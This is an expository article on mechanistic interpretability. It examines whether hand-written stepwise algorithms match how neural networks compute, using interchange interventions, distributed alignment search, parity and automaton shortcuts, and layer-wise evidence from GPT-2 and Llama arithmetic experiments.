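# The assumption of discrete, ordered steps in hand-written hypotheses about neural networks

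## What a hand-written algorithm assumes and how it is tested on a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Nobody writes down a network's method; training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are right, and people can learn very little from the finished weights alone. Researchers therefore often write an algorithm that a person would use to solve the task, and then test whether the network contains the algorithm's intermediate results. Such an algorithm carries the stepwise assumption, which is that the network computes a few discrete intermediate results in a fixed order. A network may instead compute many graded partial results in parallel and spread them over its layers.

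Suppose a network receives three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, and outputs their sum. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced a task of this kind in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, remarking that a person might add the first two numbers and then the third. Written as an algorithm, this is P = X + Y, followed by output = P + Z. P is an intermediate variable, a quantity the algorithm computes between input and output. On the input (2, 3, 4), P is 5 and the output is 9.

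### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Most of the relevant experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The prompt "2+3+4=" has six tokens. At each token position, the network holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector starts as a learned code for its token, called the embedding, and then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

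A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, and their job is transport: a head takes information from the vector at one position and adds it to the vector at another. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites anything. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that after L layers the vector at a given position is

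r(L) = e + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)],

where e is the embedding and a(i) and m(i) are the contributions of the attention part and the MLP of layer i. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position, here the equals sign, into a probability for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two properties of the stream that matter when looking for P. First, information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. If layer 5 adds X + Y, layer 6 can normally still read X and Y separately. Second, the stream has no preferred coordinates. If the whole space were rotated and the weights changed to match, the network would behave exactly as before. A quantity such as P can therefore lie along a direction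 that mixes hundreds of the 768 entries, and other quantities can use the same entries along other directions. A group of such directions spans a subspace.

Position also limits where each sum can be computed. In GPT-2 and similar models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the position of the 3 can use information from the 2 but not the 4. The model can therefore compute X + Y as early as the second number, but the total only at the third number or later.

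### The algorithm as a causal model

Causal models describe an algorithm and a network in the same terms, so that the two can be compared. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. The addition algorithm has three input variables, an intermediate variable P with values from 2 to 20, and an output variable with values from 3 to 30. The network is also a causal model. Its variables are thousands of real-valued activations, and its weights determine the mechanisms. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and sets its value by hand. If P is set to 6, the algorithm returns 10 on the input (2, 3, 4), although X and Y still add up to 5.

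Correct answers alone cannot show which algorithm a network uses. P could instead stand for Y + Z, with X added afterwards, or for X alone, with all the addition left to the end. In the trivial model, P is X + Y + Z and the output repeats it. That hypothesis passes without explaining anything because it has no internal structure beyond the final answer. All of these algorithms give the same output for each of the 1,000 possible inputs. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives a smaller example: a network that maps 1 to 4, 2 to 6 and 3 to 8 might double its input and add two, or add one and double the result. On the standard view, which Morrison later questions, the network adds one first only if some part of it corresponds to x + 1.

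An alignment is a proposal about which part of the network corresponds to each variable of the algorithm. In the formal definition of Geiger and colleagues, it assigns each variable its own set of network variables and a map that translates the states of that set into values of the variable. Network variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into a set of leftovers. For P, which stands for X + Y, an alignment might pick the residual stream at the second number after layer 6. The map would then translate whatever state occurs there on the input (2, 3, 4) as "P = 5". If the same state also occurred on an input with a different X + Y, the map would have to give one state two values, and the alignment would fail before any experiment.

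### Swapping an internal value

The experiment copies a value from one run of the network into another. Let (2, 3, 4) be the base input and (5, 1, 6) the source input, from which the value is copied. The experimenter runs the network on the source input and records the state at the location aligned with P. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, replaces the state at that location with the recorded one, and lets the remaining layers finish. This is an interchange intervention, which much of the literature calls activation patching. The same operation on the algorithm gives P its source value, 5 + 1 = 6, and leaves Z at its base value, 4, so the output changes from 9 to 10.

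Outputs other than 10 are also informative. An output of 9 means the swap had no effect. An output of 12, the source's own total, means the swapped location carried over the whole answer. A language model outputs probabilities, so it may also split them between 9 and 10. This suggests a graded effect, in which the swapped state pushes the answer towards 10 while something the swap left unchanged pushes it towards 9.

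However, a single pair can be misleading. With this source, a location that carries only X would also give 12, because 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, and a location that carries Y + Z would also give 9, because 1 + 6 = 3 + 4. A second source, (7, 1, 5), distinguishes these cases.

| What the location contributes | Output with source (5, 1, 6) | Output with source (7, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 9 |
| X + Y | 10 | 12 |
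| X | 12 | 14 |
| Y | 7 | 7 |
| Z | 11 | 10 |
| Y + Z | 9 | 8 |
| X + Z | 14 | 15 |
| The whole answer | 12 | 13 |

Researchers therefore run many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a set D of pairs, each with a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ N(b; L ← s) = A(b; P ← s) ],

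where the sum runs over all pairs in D. N(b; L ← s) is the network's answer on b when location L has its state from s, and A(b; P ← s) is the algorithm's answer on b when P has its value from s. The bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. When base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

If every input can serve as base and as source, a location that does nothing still scores 6.7%, because that is how often two random inputs share the same X + Y and the algorithm predicts no change. A location that carries the whole answer scores 10%, because Z happens to agree in that share of pairs. On a task with only two possible answers, the floor is near 50%. IIA also depends only on the network's top answer. A swap that leaves 55% of the probability on 10 and 45% on 9 counts as a full success, and the reverse counts as a full failure. An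 IIA of 0.7 can therefore come from seven pairs in ten switching completely, or from a moderate shift in every pair that changes the top answer in seven out of ten. The theory of Geiger and colleagues also allows finer measures, such as differences in probability between answers.

### Finding the right directions

Early experiments matched variables with whole groups of neurons and tried candidate groups one by one. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows with a tiny network how this can go wrong. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so that (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The network adds the two numbers, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. The obvious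 algorithm keeps the first input in one variable and the second in another. Copying the first neuron's value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, hence "false", but the algorithm predicts "true". If the pair of neurons is rotated back by 20 degrees before the swap and forward again after it, every swap gives the predicted result, because the network stores each input along a direction that combines both neurons rather than in a single neuron.

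Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns the rotation. It looks for k directions in the network's state, which form the columns of a matrix R, and swaps only the part of the state that lies along them:

h(new) = h(base) + R Rᵀ [h(source) − h(base)].

The subspace takes its source value, and everything at right angles to it keeps its base value. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's output after the swap as close as possible to the algorithm's prediction. The experimenter chooses the layer and k. DAS is still in regular use. For instance, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Llama, Meta's family of language models, does arithmetic with cyclic concepts. A search this flexible can succeed too easily, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that matching the algorithm under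 swaps is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the network uses the variable.

Swaps differ from two other common tools, decoding and ablation. Decoding uses a probe, a small model trained to read a value from the network's internal states. A value can be decodable even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose that one direction in the residual stream tracks X and another tracks Y. A linear probe can add the two and recover X + Y perfectly, even if the network never adds them. Geiger and colleagues (2021) constructed a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

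Ablation means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with an average, to see what changes. If a network stores P on a linear scale, averaging would turn every P into 11, and the input (2, 3, 4) would yield 15. An ablation can show that a component matters, but not what it holds. Geiger and colleagues formalize an ablation study as a causal model with a variable for whether the ablation took place but none for the value of the removed quantity.

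### Six claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis "P = X + Y, output = P + Z" contains at least six separate propositions, which predict different test results.

1. *Few variables.* The network condenses everything it needs from X and Y into one quantity. A small subspace should then be enough to reach an IIA near 1, and extra dimensions should add nothing. At the same depth, no subspace should let the experimenter change X without Y. If the source (7, 1, 5) can still produce a 14 there, X has kept a separate role.

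2. *One settled value each.* On any given run, P is 5 or 6 and never some of each. A successful swap should move practically all of the probability from 9 to 10. A network that kept several weighted candidates for P would leave some probability on each of the corresponding totals.

3. *A sharp boundary between steps.* Up to some layer X and Y are still separate, and from the next layer on there is P. The IIA for P should jump at that point, and the IIA for X alone should collapse there. In GPT-2 small, trained on this very sum, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found a gradual transition instead.

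4. *A fixed order.* P comes before the total. Swapping P should change the answer only in layers where the network has not yet formed the total. Deeper in the network P may still be decodable, but the swap should leave the 9 in place.

5. *No route around the variable.* Whatever X and Y contribute to the output passes through P. Take (5, 1, 4), whose total is 10, and hold P at 5, its value on (2, 3, 4). The output should drop to 9. If it stays at 10, or hovers between the two, X and Y reach the output along some other path. Ablating P should likewise leave a network whose answers depend on Z and on nothing else.

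6. *The same steps for every input.* The network adds X and Y first on (2, 3, 4) and on (9, 8, 1) alike, so the IIA should be equally high in every region of the input space. If swaps succeed reliably on some inputs and fail on others, the average conceals the difference. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a method for locating the inputs on which a hypothesis holds and finding out what sets them apart.

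These claims can fail separately. A network might form a definite X + Y at one layer and still pass X and Y to the output along a second path, in which case five of the claims could still hold. One result often fits several failures. Probability would be divided between 9 and 10 if P held two weighted values, or if P were definite but had a second route beside it. An IIA of 0.7 fits both cases, and it also fits a network that uses P on only some inputs.

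### Where the steps come from

People write such algorithms for understandable reasons. Describing what a task demands usually means breaking it into parts, and cognitive science has long treated those parts as a description of the mind. Morrison traces the idea that brains implement algorithms to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon and to the vision scientist David Marr. Conscious calculation can also proceed in steps, and someone who adds 2, 3 and 4 on paper can report having reached 5 before 9. Programming may be the strongest influence, since a program computes named variables line by line. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program or algorithm can take the form of a causal model, so code is easily turned into a hypothesis about a network. Elhage and colleagues compare their project to a programmer's attempt to turn compiled software back into readable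 source code, though compiled software, unlike a trained network, began as source code.

The method also favours full, runnable algorithms. To score a swap, the experimenter has to know what the algorithm would have returned, which is easiest to find out by running it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that researchers must therefore postulate a particular algorithm before they have studied the network, and can only study tasks for which a complete algorithm exists. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) instead tries to infer the high-level model from the low-level system.

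Sometimes the hand-written algorithm fits very well. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on this task and used DAS to look for the two intermediate results. In the first layer they reached an IIA of 1.00, while matching the two results with groups of individual neurons gave at most 0.73. In the second layer the scores lay between 0.51 and 0.67, close to the floor of 0.5, as one would expect if the network had already compared the two results. The researchers could not break the subspace for "the first pair matches" down into the identities of the objects, so the network seems to compute the relation itself. Morrison is less hopeful about networks in general and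 writes that for the vast majority of them, nobody has found parts that correspond to the steps of an algorithm, perhaps because the parts do not exist.

The theory of causal abstraction requires none of the six claims. To show its range, Geiger and colleagues write a causal model of bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order. Their model has infinitely many variables. They then merge all the successive contents of each place in the list into one variable. Each variable's value is now the entire history of that place, and the variables depend on one another in a circle, so none comes first. A variable in this theory does have exactly one value on each run, but that value may be a real number, a vector or a list of weighted candidates, so the theory allows a graded P.

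The theory also allows the other assumptions to be relaxed. An alignment can assign activations from several layers to one variable, so it doesn't need a sharp boundary. Another example from the same paper is a model that finds the larger of two numbers, in which the inputs affect the output both directly and through intermediate variables. Pîslar and colleagues combine several methods in a single causal model. In their illustration, the model adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and computes the total directly when X is greater than 6.

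The theory allows circular dependence among variables, but Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions, the usual test, only for models without it. A researcher who uses this test therefore assumes some order among the variables, even if only that inputs come before the output. The rest of the stepwise assumption comes from the algorithm the researcher chooses to write.

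## How a step-by-step task can be computed in parallel

A sequential algorithm and a network can agree on every input and still share few intermediate results. The parity task is small enough to check this by hand. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A person would probably go through the string from left to right and keep a running parity r:

r(1) = b(1), r(t) = r(t−1) ⊕ b(t).

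The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining eight bits takes seven XORs, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before it.

### Seven steps or three levels

Seven XORs also fit into a balanced tree, which combines neighbouring bits, then neighbouring pairs, then the two halves. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, the tree looks like this:

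| Level | Bits combined | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 0 |

The first results on the tree's three levels are the running parities after bits 2, 4 and 8. The tree does not compute the running parities after bits 3, 5, 6 and 7, but it does compute the parities of bits 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 5–8, which the running method never produces.

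Suppose a network computes this tree, and a researcher who expects running parities tests it with interchange interventions on random strings. If the researcher copies the tree's result for bits 1–4 from the source, the output always matches the algorithm's prediction for r(4), so the IIA is 1. The result for bits 1–2 also matches r(2). The last result matches r(8), but only because r(8) is the answer.

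For r(3), swapping any one result in the tree scores 0.5, which is the floor. The algorithm predicts the parity of the source's bits 1–3 together with the base's bits 4–8. Swapping the result for bits 1–2 leaves bit 3 at its base value, while swapping the result for bits 1–4 also brings in the source's bit 4. In each case, the output is right only if that bit is the same in both strings, which is true of half of all pairs. r(5), r(6) and r(7) also score 0.5 because of similar mismatches.

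Swapping several results at once can change the conclusion. If the researcher copies the results for bits 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 together, the output matches the prediction for r(6) every time, although the network never combines those three values into a single value. The swap transfers three bits of information where the algorithm has only one, so the size of the swapped subspace matters as much as the score. No set of first-level results can do the same for r(3), r(5) or r(7), because the first level has already combined bit 3 with bit 4, bit 5 with bit 6, and bit 7 with bit 8.

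### From parity to finite automata

The rearrangement works because XOR is associative, meaning that (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c equals a ⊕ (b ⊕ c). Any associative operation on T items can be arranged as a tree of ⌈log₂ T⌉ levels, so a thousand items take 10 levels instead of 999 steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses this count to bound the number of dependent operations in one pass of a language model. For example, computing an attention score from two vectors of 256 numbers takes one level to multiply them elementwise and eight to sum the products.

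A finite automaton can be computed in parallel, even though its definition is sequential. It has a finite set Q of states and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol, q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t)). Each symbol is also a function from states to states, and composing functions is always associative, so the effects of several symbols can be combined before the state they act on is known. For example, if a lamp has the commands "toggle", "switch on" and "do nothing", then "switch on" followed by "toggle" leaves it off, whether or not it was on before. A network can therefore work out the joint effect of symbols 5–8 at the same time as that of symbols 1–4, and apply both to the starting state at the end. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) defines state tracking in these terms, as composition in a monoid, which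 is a set with an associative operation and a neutral element.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, formalised the idea and proved theorems about it. They call a network a shortcut if it reproduces T steps of an automaton and its depth grows more slowly than T. They also look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially, since a wide enough network could memorise every sequence.

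Their general theorem shows that a transformer can simulate T steps of any finite automaton with a depth of at most a constant times log T and vectors whose size is proportional to the number of states. In the proof, each position starts with a table that lists, for every state, the next state that the symbol at that position would lead to. At each level of the tree, an attention head fetches the table of a neighbouring block, and the MLP composes the two tables. A researcher who hypothesised the obvious step-by-step algorithm would look for states in the network's intermediate results, which are mostly these tables.

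For a large class of automata, which Liu and colleagues call solvable, the depth does not depend on T and is bounded by O(|Q|² log |Q|), where |Q| is the number of states. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks automata into simple components, much as an integer breaks into primes. Solvable automata need only two types of component, counters that wrap around and resettable memory cells, and a single transformer layer can simulate either. For a counter, attention adds up the relevant symbols at all positions at once, and the MLP takes the remainder. For a memory cell, an attention head finds the latest symbol that changed it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) identifies this ability to look back over the whole input as a main reason transformers handle state tracking as well as they do.

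Parity is such a counter. One layer can count the ones and then determine whether the count is odd, and that network does not compute even r(2) or r(4). Computing the answer in parallel requires more width. In the general construction, the bound on the size of the MLPs is doubly exponential in the number of states and also grows with T.

These theorems show that shortcuts exist, but do not show whether training finds them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings. None of the networks had enough layers to compute the 100 steps at one step per layer. However, training was unstable, and the more complex automata needed deeper networks.

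The shortcuts also generalised poorly. Networks that had learned parity on strings with about as many ones as zeros lost accuracy when that proportion changed, and did worse on strings whose number of ones had been rare in training. A network that kept a running parity would not have this weakness, because it would apply the same flip at every 1. The errors suggest that these networks count the ones, and that the MLP has learned "odd" or "even" only for counts that were common in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time, made no such errors, and neither did a transformer trained to write out its intermediate states.

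### What trained language models do with shuffles

Error patterns are indirect evidence, but Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside the networks in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. Their models read a sequence of 100 permutations, or shuffles, of three or five objects and predict the arrangement after each one. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model with twelve layers, trained further on the task.

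They compared four mechanisms for composing a sequence of permutations. A sequential one composes one more permutation per layer. A parallel one finishes after a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the sequence. An associative one doubles the number of permutations it combines at each layer, so that after layer l, position t holds the product of the last 2^l permutations up to t. A parity-associative one first computes whether the arrangement is an even or an odd number of pairwise swaps away from the start, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then finds the rest associatively. The network can compute this parity in a few layers because it only has to count the odd permutations.

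To tell the sequential and associative mechanisms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, ran the model on the changed sequence, and restored the original internal states for the first few positions at a chosen layer. They then checked whether the original answer came back. With eight permutations, the associative mechanism requires restoring position 1 before the first layer, positions 1–2 after it, positions 1–4 after the second and all eight after the third. The sequential mechanism would require restoring one more position with each layer. The researchers also trained linear probes to read the current arrangement at each layer. The share of positions where a probe succeeds should rise linearly across layers for the sequential mechanism and double with each layer for the associative one.

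Every model analysed in this way fitted either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and the two methods agreed on which. None fitted the sequential pattern, and none was fully parallel, even with three objects, where a constant-depth solution exists. In the parity-associative models, probes could read the parity in early layers, and some attention heads attended specifically to odd permutations. Restoring only part of the sequence in the middle layers gave predictions with the wrong parity, as expected. In the associative models, the parity was linearly readable only at the final layer, if at all.

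Changing the order of the training data was enough to change which mechanism a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism and those trained from scratch the parity-associative one, while GPT-2 models split about evenly. Models that learned the associative mechanism generally did better on long sequences. Li and colleagues describe their patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for a mechanism, and they leave open whether models use the same methods to follow a situation in ordinary text.

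With the associative mechanism, the model can also compute a correct running state without using it to compute the next one. Position 7 must end up with the arrangement after seven permutations, because the model has to output it there. Position 8 does not use that arrangement. It combines its own product of permutations 5–8 with the arrangement after four permutations, which it gets from position 4. Swapping the finished state at position 7 would therefore change the seventh prediction but not the eighth.

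### The order that depth imposes

A tree still has some order, because the result for bits 1–4 depends on the results for bits 1–2 and 3–4 and has to come after them. Only independent branches, such as bits 1–4 and bits 5–8, can be computed in any order or at the same time. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many levels of the tree it can compute in one pass.

For some automata, this limit appears to be strict. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can simulate a non-solvable automaton at every input length unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when each gate can count any number of inputs. NC¹ lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) explains that fixed-depth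 transformers fall within TC⁰, while composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it, and *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) still states the limit as conditional on that difference.

The limit applies to arbitrarily long inputs. If each layer combines neighboring results in pairs, twelve layers are enough for 2¹² = 4,096 symbols. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length is enough for finite automata and for deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. In its experiments on automata, the depth needed in training closely matched the theory. Training can still fail when a model has enough layers. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, transformers with two and six layers processed strings of 40 permutations of five objects and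 got at most 14.4% of the strings entirely right, although six levels of pairwise combination could cover 64 permutations.

The tables in Liu and colleagues' proof also need an entry for every state, and a program with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to list. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes it as an open question whether composing functions in general requires depth proportional to the number of functions. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) adopts the common belief that some problems are inherently serial, meaning that they can't be solved in a small number of sequential steps, however much parallel hardware is available.

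Even when a task can be done in fewer layers, each layer may have to carry more information. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) considers depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it goes before backing up. To choose the next node in a graph of N nodes, a single attention layer must deliver on the order of N² bits to the output position. With two layers, about N log N bits per layer are enough.

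A model that writes out its intermediate results is not bound by the limit of a single pass, because each written token starts a new pass. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates if it writes out T steps. Within a single pass, tasks of this type require some steps to happen in order, but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found no sign that language models use more of their layers for questions with more steps.

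### Networks trained to imitate algorithms

Networks might still learn to follow a sequential algorithm if they were trained on its steps. Research on neural algorithmic reasoning tries this by using the algorithm's intermediate states as extra training targets. Most of this work uses graph neural networks, which keep a vector for each node of a graph and update all the nodes at once from their neighbours' vectors.

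In *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) taught such networks a sequential and a parallel algorithm for each of three tasks. For searching a sorted list, they compared binary search with a method that checks every item at the same time. For sorting, they compared bubble sort with a version that swaps many neighbouring pairs in each round. The third task was finding strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another along directed edges. The networks were trained on inputs of 4 to 16 items and tested on inputs of 64. The table gives the percentage scores for four network designs, with the sequential algorithm first and the parallel one second.

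| Network design | Searching | Sorting | Connected components |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSets | 67.2 / 100 | 57.5 / 77.8 | 26.2 / 41.1 |
| GAT | 3.4 / 100 | 28.6 / 34.3 | 28.9 / 76.6 |
| MPNN | 79.8 / 100 | 34.5 / 52.4 | 34.0 / 75.0 |
| PGN | 77.2 / 100 | 50.9 / 62.0 | 35.1 / 82.3 |

Training on the parallel algorithm took less than half as long as on the sequential one for searching and connected components, and less than a quarter as long for sorting. Engelmayer and colleagues attribute the advantage to sequential algorithms leaving most of the network idle. A sequential algorithm changes one item at a time, so only about one of the network's n nodes does useful work at each step, and the others have to learn to leave their contents unchanged. But their measure of this efficiency correlated only loosely with the scores. The sorting scores also varied widely across the three runs in each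 average, and the paired algorithms differ in more than parallelism.

*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) controlled for some of those differences by comparing depth-first search with breadth-first search, which explores all neighbours of the visited nodes together. On graphs larger than those in training, networks averaged 94.8% on breadth-first search and 11.8% on depth-first search. Longer records of intermediate states did not explain the gap. Networks still scored 92.9% on breadth-first search when its records were lengthened to show one neighbour at a time, and only 11.7% on depth-first search when its records were simplified. On graphs of the sizes seen in training, networks scored about 99% on both algorithms, so the difficulty is in learning a version of depth-first search that also works on larger graphs.

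Training a network on an algorithm's steps did not ensure that it followed them. Saldyt and Kambhampati found that networks trained on the intermediate states of a textbook algorithm predicted those states well only early in the run. After that, their attention patterns also departed from the algorithm. For breadth-first search, training without the intermediate states gave a higher score, 98.7%.

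### An exact algorithm made of local checks

Fast parallel circuits can be hard to recognise as algorithms at all. Consider adding two eight-bit numbers x and y. The school method goes from right to left and passes a carry from each place to the next. A parallel circuit can compute every carry directly. Number the places from 0 on the right. Let g(j) be true if both numbers have a 1 at place j, which generates a carry, and let p(k) be true if exactly one of them has a 1 at place k, which passes on any carry that arrives. Then the carry into place i is

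c(i) = OR over all j < i of [ g(j) AND p(j+1) AND … AND p(i−1) ],

and the digit at place i is p(i) ⊕ c(i). If gates can take any number of inputs, this takes four rounds of simple operations, however long the numbers are: the g and p values, the bracketed checks, the ORs and the digits.

With eight bits, the circuit has 36 bracketed checks, each of which detects one specific pattern, such as "place 2 generates a carry and places 3 and 4 pass it on". The circuit is exact on every input, but a researcher who looked at the checks one by one would see what look like unrelated rules. They might well conclude that the network has memorised tricks, like the heuristics that researchers have found in language models doing arithmetic. Removing a single check would not reveal the method either. For example, the check for a carry that travels from place 0 out past place 7 matters for only one in 512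 random pairs of numbers.

An interchange intervention on a carry would only partly match the school method. Every carry of the school method exists in the circuit, and swapping c(3) changes the digit at place 3 as predicted. In the school method, a new c(3) can also change c(4) and the digits beyond it, but this can't happen in the circuit because the circuit computes c(4) from its own four checks.

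An ordinary computer program that lists the legal moves in a board game may consist of a few nested loops, but the processor runs it as a long series of small tests. Someone without the source code would have to infer the loops mainly from the order of those tests, and parallel hardware removes that order by running many tests at once.

In complexity theory, such a set of checks counts as an algorithm if one program can generate the checks for every input size. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so a method for all sizes is a family of circuits, and the family is called uniform if one program can generate every member. The formula for c(i) is short and produces the right checks for numbers of any length. A collection of heuristics would have no such formula and would leave some inputs uncovered. Individual checks look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to find out whether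 one rule generates them all and whether they cover every input.

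## Partial scores: gradual change across layers and differences between inputs

If a network formed X + Y at the same layer for every input, the IIA would change abruptly at that layer. Many experiments instead give scores such as 0.5 or 0.8 over a range of layers. These scores could occur because the network forms X + Y gradually in every run, or because it forms X + Y at different layers for different inputs.

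### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it answered every prompt of the form "X+Y+Z=" correctly. Their version picks one answer from a fixed list instead of predicting the next token. They trained it on 2,560 prompts, but only 1,000 different prompts exist, so a random sample of that size would contain about 92% of them. The model could therefore have memorised many answers, and its inner workings may be less orderly than those of a model that had to generalise.

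The researchers then wrote seven algorithms, each with a single intermediate variable P. In three of them P is X, Y or Z alone, in another three it is X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z, and in the last it is X + Y + Z. Each algorithm computes its output by adding to P any inputs that P leaves out. For each algorithm and each of the twelve layers, they used DAS to search for P in the residual stream at all six positions together, or 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. They tried subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, and the size made little difference.

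Up to layer 4, the search found separate subspaces for X, Y and Z, so the model had not yet added anything. At layer 11 it found only the total. In the layers between, every algorithm except the one for the total was only partly accurate, and the scores changed gradually from layer to layer.

X + Y and Z scored higher in these middle layers than the other partial results. A high score for X + Y alone would be weak evidence that the network had added the two numbers, because a subspace that holds X and Y separately also passes the test. Copying both numbers copies their sum. Stronger evidence for an actual sum would be that swaps of X + Y and of Z still succeed when swaps of X alone no longer do. The higher scores for X + Y and Z fit this pattern only partly, since neither was perfect.

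Pîslar and colleagues think that X + Y does better than Y + Z and X + Z because no position can attend to later ones. The model can compute X + Y before it reaches Z, but it can compute Y + Z or X + Z only from the position of Z onward, where all three numbers are available and it could just as well add them at once.

The trivial model, the algorithm for the total, scored perfectly at every layer, including those where the network had not yet added anything. It predicts that a swap will make the network output the source's total. In early layers, swapping a subspace that carries X, Y and Z separately has that effect, as does swapping a subspace that carries the finished total in late layers. The perfect score shows only that 256 dimensions are enough to carry everything about the source that affects the answer.

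### Boundaries in larger models

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied sums of three numbers between 0 and 100 in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. In the early layers, the researchers replaced the state at every position with an average over many prompts that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The average keeps what the model has computed about that one number and removes information about the others. Accuracy stayed high when they did this in the first 15 layers and collapsed when they added the sixteenth. They then let only the last position receive information from the others, and two layers of this were enough. Under all these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the prompts that it could solve without them.

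Llama 3 therefore does not depend on a sum of the first two numbers at an earlier position, although its attention runs in the same direction as GPT-2's. It may still compute that sum there. The sharp boundary also reflects how the numbers are moved more than how they are added. They reach the last position within two layers, which leaves another 15 layers in which the model could add them suddenly or gradually.

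*Arithmetic in the Wild* locates the calculation within a few layers for questions about weekdays, months and hours. In Llama, the number to add is copied to the last position at layer 15, and the starting day, month or hour is copied there soon afterwards. The answer appears at that position around layer 18. This transition is much shorter than the one in GPT-2 small, which takes up more than half of the network.

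*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 additions of two three-digit numbers. It used the logit lens, which converts the state after an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it were the final state. The layer at which the correct sum first became the top prediction varied between inputs, from 23 to 31, with a peak at 28. Probes could already decode the sum with high accuracy at around layers 16 to 19, well before the logit lens ranked it first.

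If different inputs switch abruptly at different layers, the average can change gradually. For example, if a tenth of the inputs switched at each of ten successive layers, the average IIA would change by only ten percentage points per layer, even though every run had a sharp boundary. The gradual curve in GPT-2 small therefore rules out a boundary at the same layer for all inputs, but each input could still have its own boundary.

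### Two readings of one half

Pîslar and colleagues conclude from their partial scores that, at a given layer, the model represents different quantities for different inputs. The scores would look the same if, for every input, X + Y partly determined the output while X and Y still influenced it separately.

The following made-up example has four inputs, A to D. In the middle column, the network has finished the step for A, B and C but not for D. In the right-hand column, all four hold a mixture. Each number is the probability of the predicted answer after a swap, which for simplicity is the same in both directions.

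| Pair | Some inputs have finished | Every input holds a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.55 |
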